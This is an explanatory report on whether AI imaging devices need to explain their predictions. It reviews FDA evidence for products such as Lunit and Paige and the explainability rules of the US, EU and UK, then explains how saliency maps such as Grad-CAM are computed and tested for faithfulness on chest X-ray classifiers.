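Lunit's software for 3D mammograms marks suspicious regions and scores them. In its reader study, which Innolitics summarizes, radiologists read 258 exams, 65 of them with cancer. Their AUC rose from 0.897 without the software to 0.915 with it, a difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0498). A later version of the software, also described by Innolitics, gives the lesion's type, location and outline, and scores both the lesion and the whole case.

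The improvement of 0.018 is the combined effect of the marks and scores, and Lunit's study can't show how much each contributed. The scores may account for all of it. Radiologists might even have reached 0.925 with the scores alone, if badly placed marks lowered their performance.

In Paige's study, each pathologist read a slide unaided and then immediately read it again with the software. This matches how the product is used in practice, but some of the gain may have come from looking twice. The software also showed the label and the mark together. About half of the cancer slides had very small tumors, half a millimeter or less, and the mark probably helped pathologists find the suspected cancer on the cancer slides, but the study didn't test this. Researchers have separated the effects of a prediction and its explanation in other experiments, though mostly outside the product authorization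 process.

### Do public summaries hide the evidence?

Most devices come with less public evidence than these examples. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 717 radiology devices authorized up to June 2024. It found clinical testing for 208 (29 percent), testing with a human user for 56 (8 percent) and prospective testing, which follows new cases as they come in, for 33 (5 percent). On this evidence, reader studies of any kind are uncommon, let alone ones that test the explanation separately.

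Diab and Lotter (2025), researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute who have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, argue that such figures are easy to misread. In *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, they distinguish how rigorously a manufacturer tested a device from how much of that testing the public can see. If a summary mentions no reader study, there may have been none, or the manufacturer may just not have described it.

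Manufacturers may have done testing that doesn't appear in the public record. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reviewed 903 AI devices and found that basic measures such as sensitivity and AUC were typically missing from that record, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. Most of those manufacturers probably did calculate them. Sivakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the summaries may underreport testing.

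Diab and Lotter describe expectations that the FDA has not written down in full. Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* reports them as saying that the agency expects test data from several hospitals that were not involved in training the model, and from patients who resemble the intended population. The type of study depends on the type of product. Triage tools mainly need tests of the software on its own, so it is not surprising when one has no reader study. Products that assist radiologists are tested largely on past cases, while in other fields prospective studies have become standard for software that interprets images by itself. Lotter adds that less information tends to be public when a manufacturer submits a modified device.

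This reply weakens the inference that a thin summary means thin testing, but much less so for explanations. Nothing in Diab and Lotter's account, as the abstract and Carey describe it, suggests that manufacturers routinely test whether a heat map is faithful to the model. The fuller summaries suggest that they do not. Lunit and Paige reported separate tests of their marks, but these covered localization and, in Paige's case, stability, not faithfulness. Companies may have run faithfulness tests without publishing them, but it would be odd for a company to pass a demanding test and leave it out of a document that describes easier ones.

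Diab and Lotter's argument relies partly on their own experience as developers, so they are well informed but have a stake in the question. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a map can't use evidence the manufacturer hasn't published. Diab and Lotter recommend mandatory checklists for public summaries and an independent database of test results.

### The market in late 2026

Alshahrani counted 18 authorizations in 2016, 335 in 2025 and another 181 in the first half of 2026. The total of 1,614 authorizations covers 1,195 distinct devices, because some were authorized more than once. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the authorizations, pathology for ten, and the general and plastic surgery panel, which reviewed DermaSensor, for nine. About a quarter of all authorizations are for scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in, so only some of the authorized products make diagnoses,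 and fewer still explain them.

Evidence that these devices help patients is scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 devices authorized up to December 2025. They could link 34 to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had any registered trial. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, called clearance "the beginning of due diligence".

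Diab and Lotter's warning applies to these numbers too. The team found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so it could have missed trials the summaries don't cite, and its automated search for publications may have missed others. The team accepts that missing public evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight is poor. But an unpublished accuracy study could not fill this gap, because accuracy on past cases doesn't show whether patients did better.

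Testing explanations raises different problems in the newest products. The FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray detector in September 2026, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The detector uses a foundation model, which learns general patterns from a large collection of images before developers adapt it to particular tasks. It locates four kinds of finding: nodules, consolidation (areas where something other than air fills the lung), abnormalities in the center of the chest, and problems around the lung such as pneumothorax. Radiologists can check those locations, but for pneumothorax a careful buyer would still ask for separate results on patients with and without a chest drain.

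In November, DeepHealth announced another clearance, for software that uses a 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next three to five years. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) describes it as the first product of its kind for 3D mammography, meant to find women at elevated risk who have no apparent signs of cancer. If such a product came with a heat map, testing the map's faithfulness would be more direct than scoring its localization, because testers would have no tumor to outline on the day of the scan.

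Other companies are developing software that drafts the radiologist's report. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes the designation given in June 2026 to Aidoc's First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it does not permit the company to sell the product. A draft finding such as "a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung" is a prediction in words, although it reads like a radiologist's reasoning. A radiologist can check the finding against the X-ray, but this check does not show what led the model to write it.

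Authorized products that generate text with a language model are not yet easy to count because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* doesn't identify them. The agency plans to identify them in a future update and has encouraged manufacturers to include the information in their public summaries.

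## What do regulators ask of explanations?

Laws and regulatory guidance mostly don't require explainability, although researchers and vendors often say they do. The United States and the United Kingdom have no general rule that imaging AI must explain its predictions. The European Union has passed a law that comes closer, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it leaves the form of any explanation open. The most direct regulatory statement on whether a manufacturer must test an explanation it chooses to supply is one paragraph in an FDA draft.

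### Decision-support software and the FDA

The belief that American law demands explanations may come from a rule about decision-support software, which gives health professionals advice about individual patients. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that the agency last reissued on January 29, covers the four criteria that the software has to meet. They concern what the maker intends the software to do:

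1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

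Software is exempt from device law only if it meets all four criteria, and software that analyzes X-rays can't meet the one about images. Explaining its output therefore wouldn't exempt it, although the independent-review criterion seems to require an explanation. The FDA's definition of a medical image includes CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound scans, as well as pathology and dermatology images. It also includes pictures taken for non-medical purposes if software later analyzes them for a medical one, which presumably covers an ordinary photo that shows a mole.

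The FDA regulates imaging software as a device even when a doctor can review the basis for its output, so a better explanation would not exempt it. The FDA's examples include a program that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is, and another that analyzes the geometry of a skin lesion to decide whether it is malignant. A third counts cells on digital slides, and a fourth uses an abnormality's size, shape and appearance to produce a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The FDA classes all four as devices. It tells readers to assume that an example meets every criterion it is not said to fail, and it does not say that any of these four fails the criterion on independent review.

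FDA enforcement depends on whether the software works from the image or from someone's description of it. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, as long as the suggestion follows clinical guidelines and a professional finalizes the text. If the same software analyzes the image to produce the findings, it remains a device under active oversight.

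### What "reviewing the basis" involves

For software that works from records instead of images, the FDA recommends that the maker state who the software is for and what information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data for doctors to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The output should point out anything missing or unusual in the individual patient's information.

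Much of this describes the software in general and would be the same for every patient. The FDA does want doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, but its examples are tasks such as matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. That kind of reasoning is easy to display when the software follows written rules, and much harder when the software is a network with eight million weights.

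One FDA example close to imaging is software that analyzes a woman's medical record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and discloses its purpose, intended users and summary performance. The software still fails the FDA's independent-review criterion because the maker hasn't adequately disclosed which information the software uses or how the development and test data differed, and because doctors can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". In expecting doctors to see those variables, the FDA is asking for an explanation of an individual prediction.

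For this criterion, the FDA does not ask for evidence that an explanation is faithful, such as a test of whether the key variables a maker lists actually drove the output. It says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach meets the criterion. That testing would examine whether doctors understand the list, but not whether it is accurate.

Software that fails the criterion counts as a device, and its maker can still legally sell it by meeting the FDA's device requirements. Providing an explanation is therefore one of the conditions for exempting decision-support software from those requirements. Imaging AI is not eligible for this exemption, however well its makers explain their models.

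The FDA connects the criterion to automation bias, in which a doctor relies too much on software and may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Because this bias grows when a decision is urgent, the FDA does not accept that doctors can independently review advice on critical, time-sensitive decisions, however much information the software provides. The same reasoning applies to a heat map on an emergency head scan, since a radiologist who has only two minutes can do little to check it.

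### The draft that warns about misleading explanations

Imaging products go through device review, and the most relevant advice for that review is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. In Appendix B, the FDA writes that explainability tools and visualizations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output. But it warns that these tools "could also significantly mislead users" if manufacturers don't design them well and validate them for their intended users. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to develop and validate them "through appropriate testing".

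The FDA doesn't specify appropriate testing in that paragraph, but its reference to the target user group suggests tests with users, which Appendix D covers in more detail. A usability evaluation should show that users can find, understand and apply the information a device gives them. For a complex product, the FDA suggests a clinical study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. Manufacturers who use such an evaluation as evidence that they have controlled a risk should set the protocol and analysis in advance.

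This testing would catch a heat map that users misread, but it could easily miss one that users read as intended and that is wrong about the model. For example, the pneumothorax classifier that relied on chest drains might come with a blurred map covering both the drain and the air beside it. Radiologists asked what the map means would say that the model found signs of a collapsed lung in the highlighted area. The map would pass because the manufacturer intended that reading, even though nobody had checked whether the model based its score on the air or the drain.

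Appendix C, on performance testing, comes closer to some of the other tests. The FDA says that an image classifier may be sensitive to small shifts or rotations, changes in lighting and random noise, and that manufacturers may need to consider such factors when they study how much a device's output varies. Running the same study on a heat map would test its stability. The FDA also says that validation should address "all outputs", but its examples are continuous values, categories and risk scores. A strict reviewer could count a heat map as an output, though a manufacturer could reply that the FDA meant numbers and labels.

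The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately, so a warning in the manual might not be enough to address the risk from a misleading heat map. The agency also reports that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That is a benefit only if the device is worth using, and a persuasive but unfaithful heat map could presumably make people more willing too.

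Appendix D contains the clearest evidence that the FDA does not require explanations. In it, the FDA accepts that explaining a deep neural network well enough for users to completely understand the basis of its recommendations may not be feasible, even if they have full information about its inputs, nodes and weights. Users may therefore be unable to easily verify a recommendation themselves. The FDA treats this as a risk for manufacturers to manage, for instance through training and usability testing, rather than a bar to sale.

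### How much force the draft has

The document will remain advisory even when final. The binding rules are more general and require manufacturers to validate a device for its intended use. For radiology software that both detects and diagnoses disease, a federal regulation also requires manufacturers to test whether the product improves readers' performance. Such a test, like Lunit's reader study, can't isolate the effect of a heat map.

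The evidence a manufacturer needs therefore depends heavily on what it says the explanation is for. A company that presents its marks as pointing to suspected cancer, as Lunit and Paige did, can rely on evidence of localization. A company that said its map shows why the model gave its score would arguably need evidence of faithfulness. This gives companies a reason to claim only that the marks locate suspected cancer. That would be honest, but a radiologist could still take the map as the model's reason.

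Manufacturers that follow the draft might not make the results public either. In a device's public summary, the FDA recommends describing how the device uses AI, the model's type and limitations, the data, the statistical confidence of predictions and any plans for updates. The list does not include tests of explanations. A manufacturer could therefore test its heat map carefully and describe every recommended item in full, and outsiders still could not tell that it had tested the heat map.

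The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, then moved it to the top priorities that Taylor reported in October. At that point the agency had neither finalized nor withdrawn the draft, so the paragraph on explanations could still change.

The October list also includes a plan to draft guidance on generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterward. Any resulting guidance could affect models that write a rationale in sentences, which are even harder to cover with advice about visualizations.

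### Transparency without an explanation

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic.

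In the principles, the regulators ask developers to share the logic "when available," but don't tell them to keep a device off the market until they can. The principles are not binding. They focus on who needs information, why they need it, and what information to give them, where, when and how.

By this definition, a product can be transparent without explaining any individual prediction. Suppose a manual states that a pneumothorax classifier performs much worse on patients without a chest drain. A doctor who reads this knows to be careful when using the classifier on those patients. The doctor might never discover the problem from a heat map on each X-ray.

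The three regulators had already published joint principles on good machine learning practice in 2021. In one of these, they ask developers to consider whether people can interpret a model's output, and to focus on how well the person and the model perform together. This principle favors reader studies over tests of the model alone, but it includes no method for checking whether an explanation is faithful.

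### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A medical AI system falls into this class if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside organization to assess the product. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this class covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including software for diagnostic imaging. Devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the class.

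Article 13 of the EU AI Act is the main provision behind the claim that the EU demands explainability. It requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". In a hospital, the legal user, or "deployer", would usually be the hospital itself. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

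This means a manufacturer must describe any explanation feature the product has, but doesn't have to add one. A score can also be interpretable without an explanation. If 82 of every 100 patients who score 82 percent have pneumonia, a doctor who knows this can use the score sensibly without knowing how the model arrived at it.

The Act could also be read more strictly. One recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability". An assessor could argue that nobody can properly interpret a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it. But recitals don't create duties by themselves, and the binding text refers to interpreting the output, not to understanding the model's reasoning. Until courts or technical standards settle this, manufacturers can reasonably disagree about how much explanation they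 must provide.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Critics of untested heat maps could cite the word "correctly", because a misleading map would make a correct interpretation less likely.

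Article 9 of the Act strengthens this argument by requiring providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the requirements, including those on transparency and oversight. A manufacturer that relied on a heat map to satisfy Article 14 would then arguably have to show that the map helps people interpret the output correctly. A convincing study would include cases in which the model was wrong or relied on a shortcut. The Act doesn't prescribe this or any other test for explanations.

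### A right to an explanation that mostly misses medical devices

Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

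The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices normally become high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead. A woman whose cancer was missed on an AI-assisted mammogram could not invoke Article 86 merely because the software was a high-risk medical device.

Some medical software may fall under both annexes. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which could be read to cover software that moves a suspected brain bleed up a radiologist's reading list. Even if it does, the patient would not necessarily receive a heat map. The hospital might explain that the software had not flagged the scan, so a radiologist read it the next morning. This would describe the AI's role in the decision but not why the model missed the bleed.

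### When the EU rules will reach medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers of medical AI to show that their devices are safe and perform as intended. For most imaging AI, a notified body checks the evidence. Notified bodies are organizations, often private companies, that national authorities designate to assess products. The regulation does not specifically require software to explain its predictions.

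In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its Artificial Intelligence Board published MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers on how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. According to the guidance, the AI Act adds to device law, so manufacturers have to satisfy both but can combine the paperwork. The guidance isn't binding, and its timetable is already out of date.

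The AI Act's requirements were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to August 2, 2028, but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86. Taylor Wessing reports that industry groups wanted device law to be the only route to compliance, and that the European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its rules don't apply directly. Lawmakers moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

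The requirements might still shrink before they take effect. The European Union has told the Commission, its executive arm, to specify by August 2027 where it will limit duties under the AI Act because other product laws already provide equal protection. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Manufacturers could point to existing rules on instructions and user errors, but it would be harder for them to argue that these rules already ensure a doctor can interpret a model's output.

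A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by making the device rules the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Taylor Wessing, writing about the May 2026 agreement on the Omnibus, said this revision was still to come and expected it to be mainly where the overlap between the device rules and the AI Act is resolved.

Many existing products will also be exempt. The new requirements apply to a system on the market before August 2, 2028 only if its design changes significantly afterward. The exemption covers new units of the same type and model, so a company that launched a product with an untested heat map in July 2028 could keep selling it for years. AI products change often, though, so how many stay exempt will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in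 any case, and this deadline might cover software for some public hospitals.

Notified bodies will check the AI requirements as part of the usual device assessment. Bodies already authorized under device law can do this if their authorization covered the relevant competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. They may struggle to find enough assessors who know how to test a saliency map.

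The assessors also have little technical guidance. A manufacturer that follows a harmonized standard, a technical specification officially recognized by the EU, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development. For now, manufacturers and notified bodies have no harmonized standard that defines what makes an output interpretable.

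### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, medical software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives of the 1990s and contain no specific requirement to explain a prediction. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Great Britain still accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so European requirements can influence what British hospitals buy.

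The MHRA has treated interpretability as a gap in regulation to fill with guidance. In a 2022 roadmap, it said existing requirements took too little account of whether people can interpret medical AI, and it planned a project called Glass Box to address this. In 2024, it set out how it would apply the government's five principles for AI, which include "appropriate transparency and explainability". That year it also joined the American and Canadian regulators in publishing the transparency principles. It has explored explainability in AI Airlock too, a program in which companies and the regulator work through difficult cases together.

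These steps suggest growing attention to explanations, but none created a legal duty to supply or test one. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare, with publication planned for 2026.

### Do regulators demand explainability?

| | Must the product include an explanation? | Must the manufacturer test one that it supplies? | Who checks? |
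|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general rule | A draft recommends it; binding rules cover the device as a whole | The FDA |
| EU, current device law | No specific rule | No specific rule; the device must perform as intended | A notified body, for most imaging AI |
| EU, from August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output; the law prescribes no form of explanation | Arguably, if the manufacturer relies on it to meet the Act's requirements | A notified body, for most imaging AI |
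| United Kingdom (Great Britain) | No specific rule | No specific rule; general safety and performance rules apply | An approved body, or the manufacturer itself for the lowest-risk devices |

The claim that regulators demand explainability could still reflect some companies' experience. An FDA reviewer or a notified body can ask questions about a particular product, and a manufacturer might find it easier to supply a heat map than to argue. If that happens often, companies could face a demand in practice that doesn't appear in any general rule. The regulatory texts can't show how common this is.

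The FDA's advice on testing visualizations applies only to manufacturers that supply them, so a company can avoid the testing by leaving out the heat map and displaying only a score. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to explain their models. It isn't necessarily bad for patients, because a product with no explanation may be safer than one with a misleading explanation.

Laws against misleading claims might offer a way to challenge an unfaithful heat map. American law prohibits false or misleading labeling, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation bars manufacturers from attributing properties to a device that it doesn't have. A manufacturer could break these rules by promising in a brochure that a heat map shows "why the AI made its decision" if the map shows something else. But someone would have to test the map against the model to prove this, and outsiders rarely have the access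 to do that.

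## How are saliency maps computed, and do they show what a radiology model used?

A saliency map is calculated from a trained network, and different calculations can give different maps for the same X-ray and score. Radiology researchers mostly use gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion or Grad-CAM. Each measures something slightly different, which matters when judging whether the map shows what the model used.

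### Gradients and occlusion

The simplest saliency map is a gradient map. For each pixel, software calculates how much the model's score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter, and colors the pixel accordingly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is w₁ for the first input and w₂ for the second, so the map displays the model's weights. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes.

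A gradient-based saliency map can miss a pixel that the model's score depends on. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel goes from black to half brightness, then stays at 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the pixel blank, even though the score would fall to 0 if the pixel were black.

Integrated gradients deals with this problem. It starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and fades in the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the steps and 0 for the rest. The average is 1 and the brightness changes by 1, so the pixel gets credit for the whole score.

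The choice of baseline matters in radiology because air looks black on an X-ray. If the baseline is also black, the pixels showing the air of a pneumothorax hardly change as the image fades in. The method multiplies by that change, so those pixels get almost no credit, however much the classifier relied on them.

Several other methods modify these two. SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient is passed back through the network, which produces crisp maps. XRAI ranks whole regions instead of single pixels.

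Occlusion masks one area of the image at a time and records the drop in the model's score. It requires no gradients, but it is slow to compute. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* applies the method to a lung cancer model and describes it as feasible because the study had only 20 images.

### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM and found that its maps were very similar to occlusion maps but took orders of magnitude less computation. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids called channels. During training, each channel comes to respond to some pattern, and its value in a cell, called the activation, is high where that pattern appears. In the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained on chest X-rays, this layer had 1,024 channels, each with 10 by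 10 cells.

The calculation has four steps:

1. For the chosen diagnosis, calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every channel.
2. Average each channel's gradients over all its cells. The average is the channel's weight, and it is negative if the channel's pattern counts against the diagnosis.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, then add the channels together cell by cell.
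4. Set every negative value to zero.

Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colors it.

A network with two channels on a two-by-two grid can show the effect of the last step. Channel A has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 in the top left cell. Channel B has a weight of −0.4 and an activation of 5 in the bottom right cell. All other activations are zero.

| Cell | Channel A × 0.5 | Channel B × −0.4 | Sum | Grad-CAM map |
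|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The map shows one bright spot in the top left. The bottom-right cell contained equally strong evidence against the diagnosis, but on the map it looks the same as the two cells where the network found no evidence.

Selvaraju and colleagues had reasons for removing the negative values. They worked mainly with everyday photographs, in which pixels that count against "dog" probably belong to something else, such as a cat. They also report that maps sometimes localize the object less well when these values are kept. Those reasons apply when the goal is to locate the dog, but a faithful account of the score has to include whatever lowered it. On a chest X-ray, lung markings that reach the chest wall are evidence against a pneumothorax, and a radiologist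 might want to know whether the classifier detected them.

Some networks, including DenseNet-121, average each channel over its grid and calculate the score from the averages with a single layer of weights. Chapagai and colleagues show that in these networks the sum of the map's cells, before negative values are set to zero, is exactly proportional to the score minus a fixed constant. In the two-channel example the cells add up to zero, so the image has not moved the score from that constant, yet the map has a bright spot. Display software often stretches the colors to fit each map's own range, so the spot could look as red as one on the map for a confident diagnosis.

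In a network with this design, the uncut map shows exactly what each cell of the last layer contributed to the score. But the cells are often too coarse to separate a drain from the air beside it. Each layer also mixes information from neighboring positions, so a cell's value can depend on parts of the X-ray outside it. In other networks, the gradients may vary from cell to cell within a channel, and a single average weight will then misstate what individual cells contributed.

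It also helps explain why Chapagai and colleagues found the maps so poor at revealing errors. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings their models flagged were false positives, depending on the model and hospital. DenseNet-121's maps were about equally concentrated on the chest whether the flag was right or wrong. A confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence of disease somewhere in the chest, and the map highlights that location.

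### Does the map depend on what the model learned?

A saliency map that only traced the ribs and the edges of the lungs might look convincing beside many diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to catch such maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Because the labels were shuffled, this network couldn't have learned any real connection between images and labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't be explaining what the original network learned.

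Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without any training.

Integrated gradients was harder to classify. With several layers randomized, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the label might now count against it. Many heat maps show only the size of each value, so a viewer could miss the change.

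*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images as well as the method. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model had learned to name, and it passed the test because its maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps from a trained and an untrained network may both outline it, so the test can't show whether a map is correct because of what the network learned or only by chance.

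Results on X-rays support this reply. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on classifiers for pneumothorax and pneumonia. A method passed if randomizing the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to an unrelated X-ray did. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed both times, but so did guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had found inadequate. XRAI failed both times. It later passed a sensitivity test on bone and joint images in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), though no method in that study met all four of its criteria.

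A developer therefore can't cite a pass on photographs of birds as evidence for a chest X-ray product. The test takes little computing, so it makes sense to run it on the product itself. It is still an easy test to pass, and the Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues passed easily. When the team randomized only the final layer of its two models, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13).

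### Comparing maps with radiologists' marks

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the eight kinds of map located disease. They had 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax, on which experts had outlined the air, and 14,863 for pneumonia, with boxes around the affected lung. They kept about a tenth of each set for testing. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. This measure treats the brightness of each pixel as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the experts' mark.

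They compared the maps with two alternatives, a network trained directly on the experts' marks and an average of all the marks on the training and tuning images, which was the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
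| Network trained on the experts' marks | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the fixed picture, which showed where each condition usually appears. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from the fixed picture on pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and scored lower on pneumonia.

These numbers are a strong reason not to use a classifier's saliency map to locate disease, and Arun and colleagues recommend detection or segmentation models instead. They are much weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because the study didn't test whether the classifiers relied on shortcuts such as chest drains.

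To test stability, Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier twice and compared the maps, using an index on which 1 means identical. On pneumothorax, the most repeatable method, XRAI, scored 0.643, compared with 0.976 for networks trained on the outlines. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, above the box-trained network's 0.802. However, two training runs can produce equally accurate classifiers that rely on different cues, and faithful maps of those classifiers should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that maps need not agree across models, but they consider agreement desirable. Their headline result, that all eight methods failed at least one test, counts low agreement as one of the failures.

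In October 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a broader comparison, CheXlocalize, a benchmark for testing saliency maps on chest X-rays. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that they evaluated seven methods on ten kinds of finding. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined the findings on 234 X-rays from 200 patients and another 668 from 500 patients. Other radiologists then marked the 668 test X-rays. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes their performance as a ceiling set by how much readers disagree, which is a fairer standard for saliency maps than perfection.

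Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did better than the other six, according to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

Chapagai and colleagues also used CheXlocalize in 2026, and their maps fell far short of radiologists. The hit rate was 57.5 percent for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 percent for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Results varied widely by type of finding. DenseNet-121's map hit an enlarged heart 96.4 percent of the time on annotated X-rays from the training hospital, but it hit thickening of the lining around the lungs 5.3 percent of the time on X-rays from Hanoi. The heart result is less impressive than it sounds, as Qiu showed with a fixed box.

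CheXlocalize could also support a better test of shortcuts than researchers usually run. One of its ten findings is "support devices", which includes chest drains. In X-rays that show both a pneumothorax and a drain, a tester could count how often the pneumothorax map peaks inside the outline of a device. A high count would suggest a shortcut, but confirming it would require removing the drain from the image and rerunning the classifier. There may be too few cases for a firm answer, since Chapagai and colleagues found only 16 pneumothoraces among the benchmark's 720 frontal X-rays.

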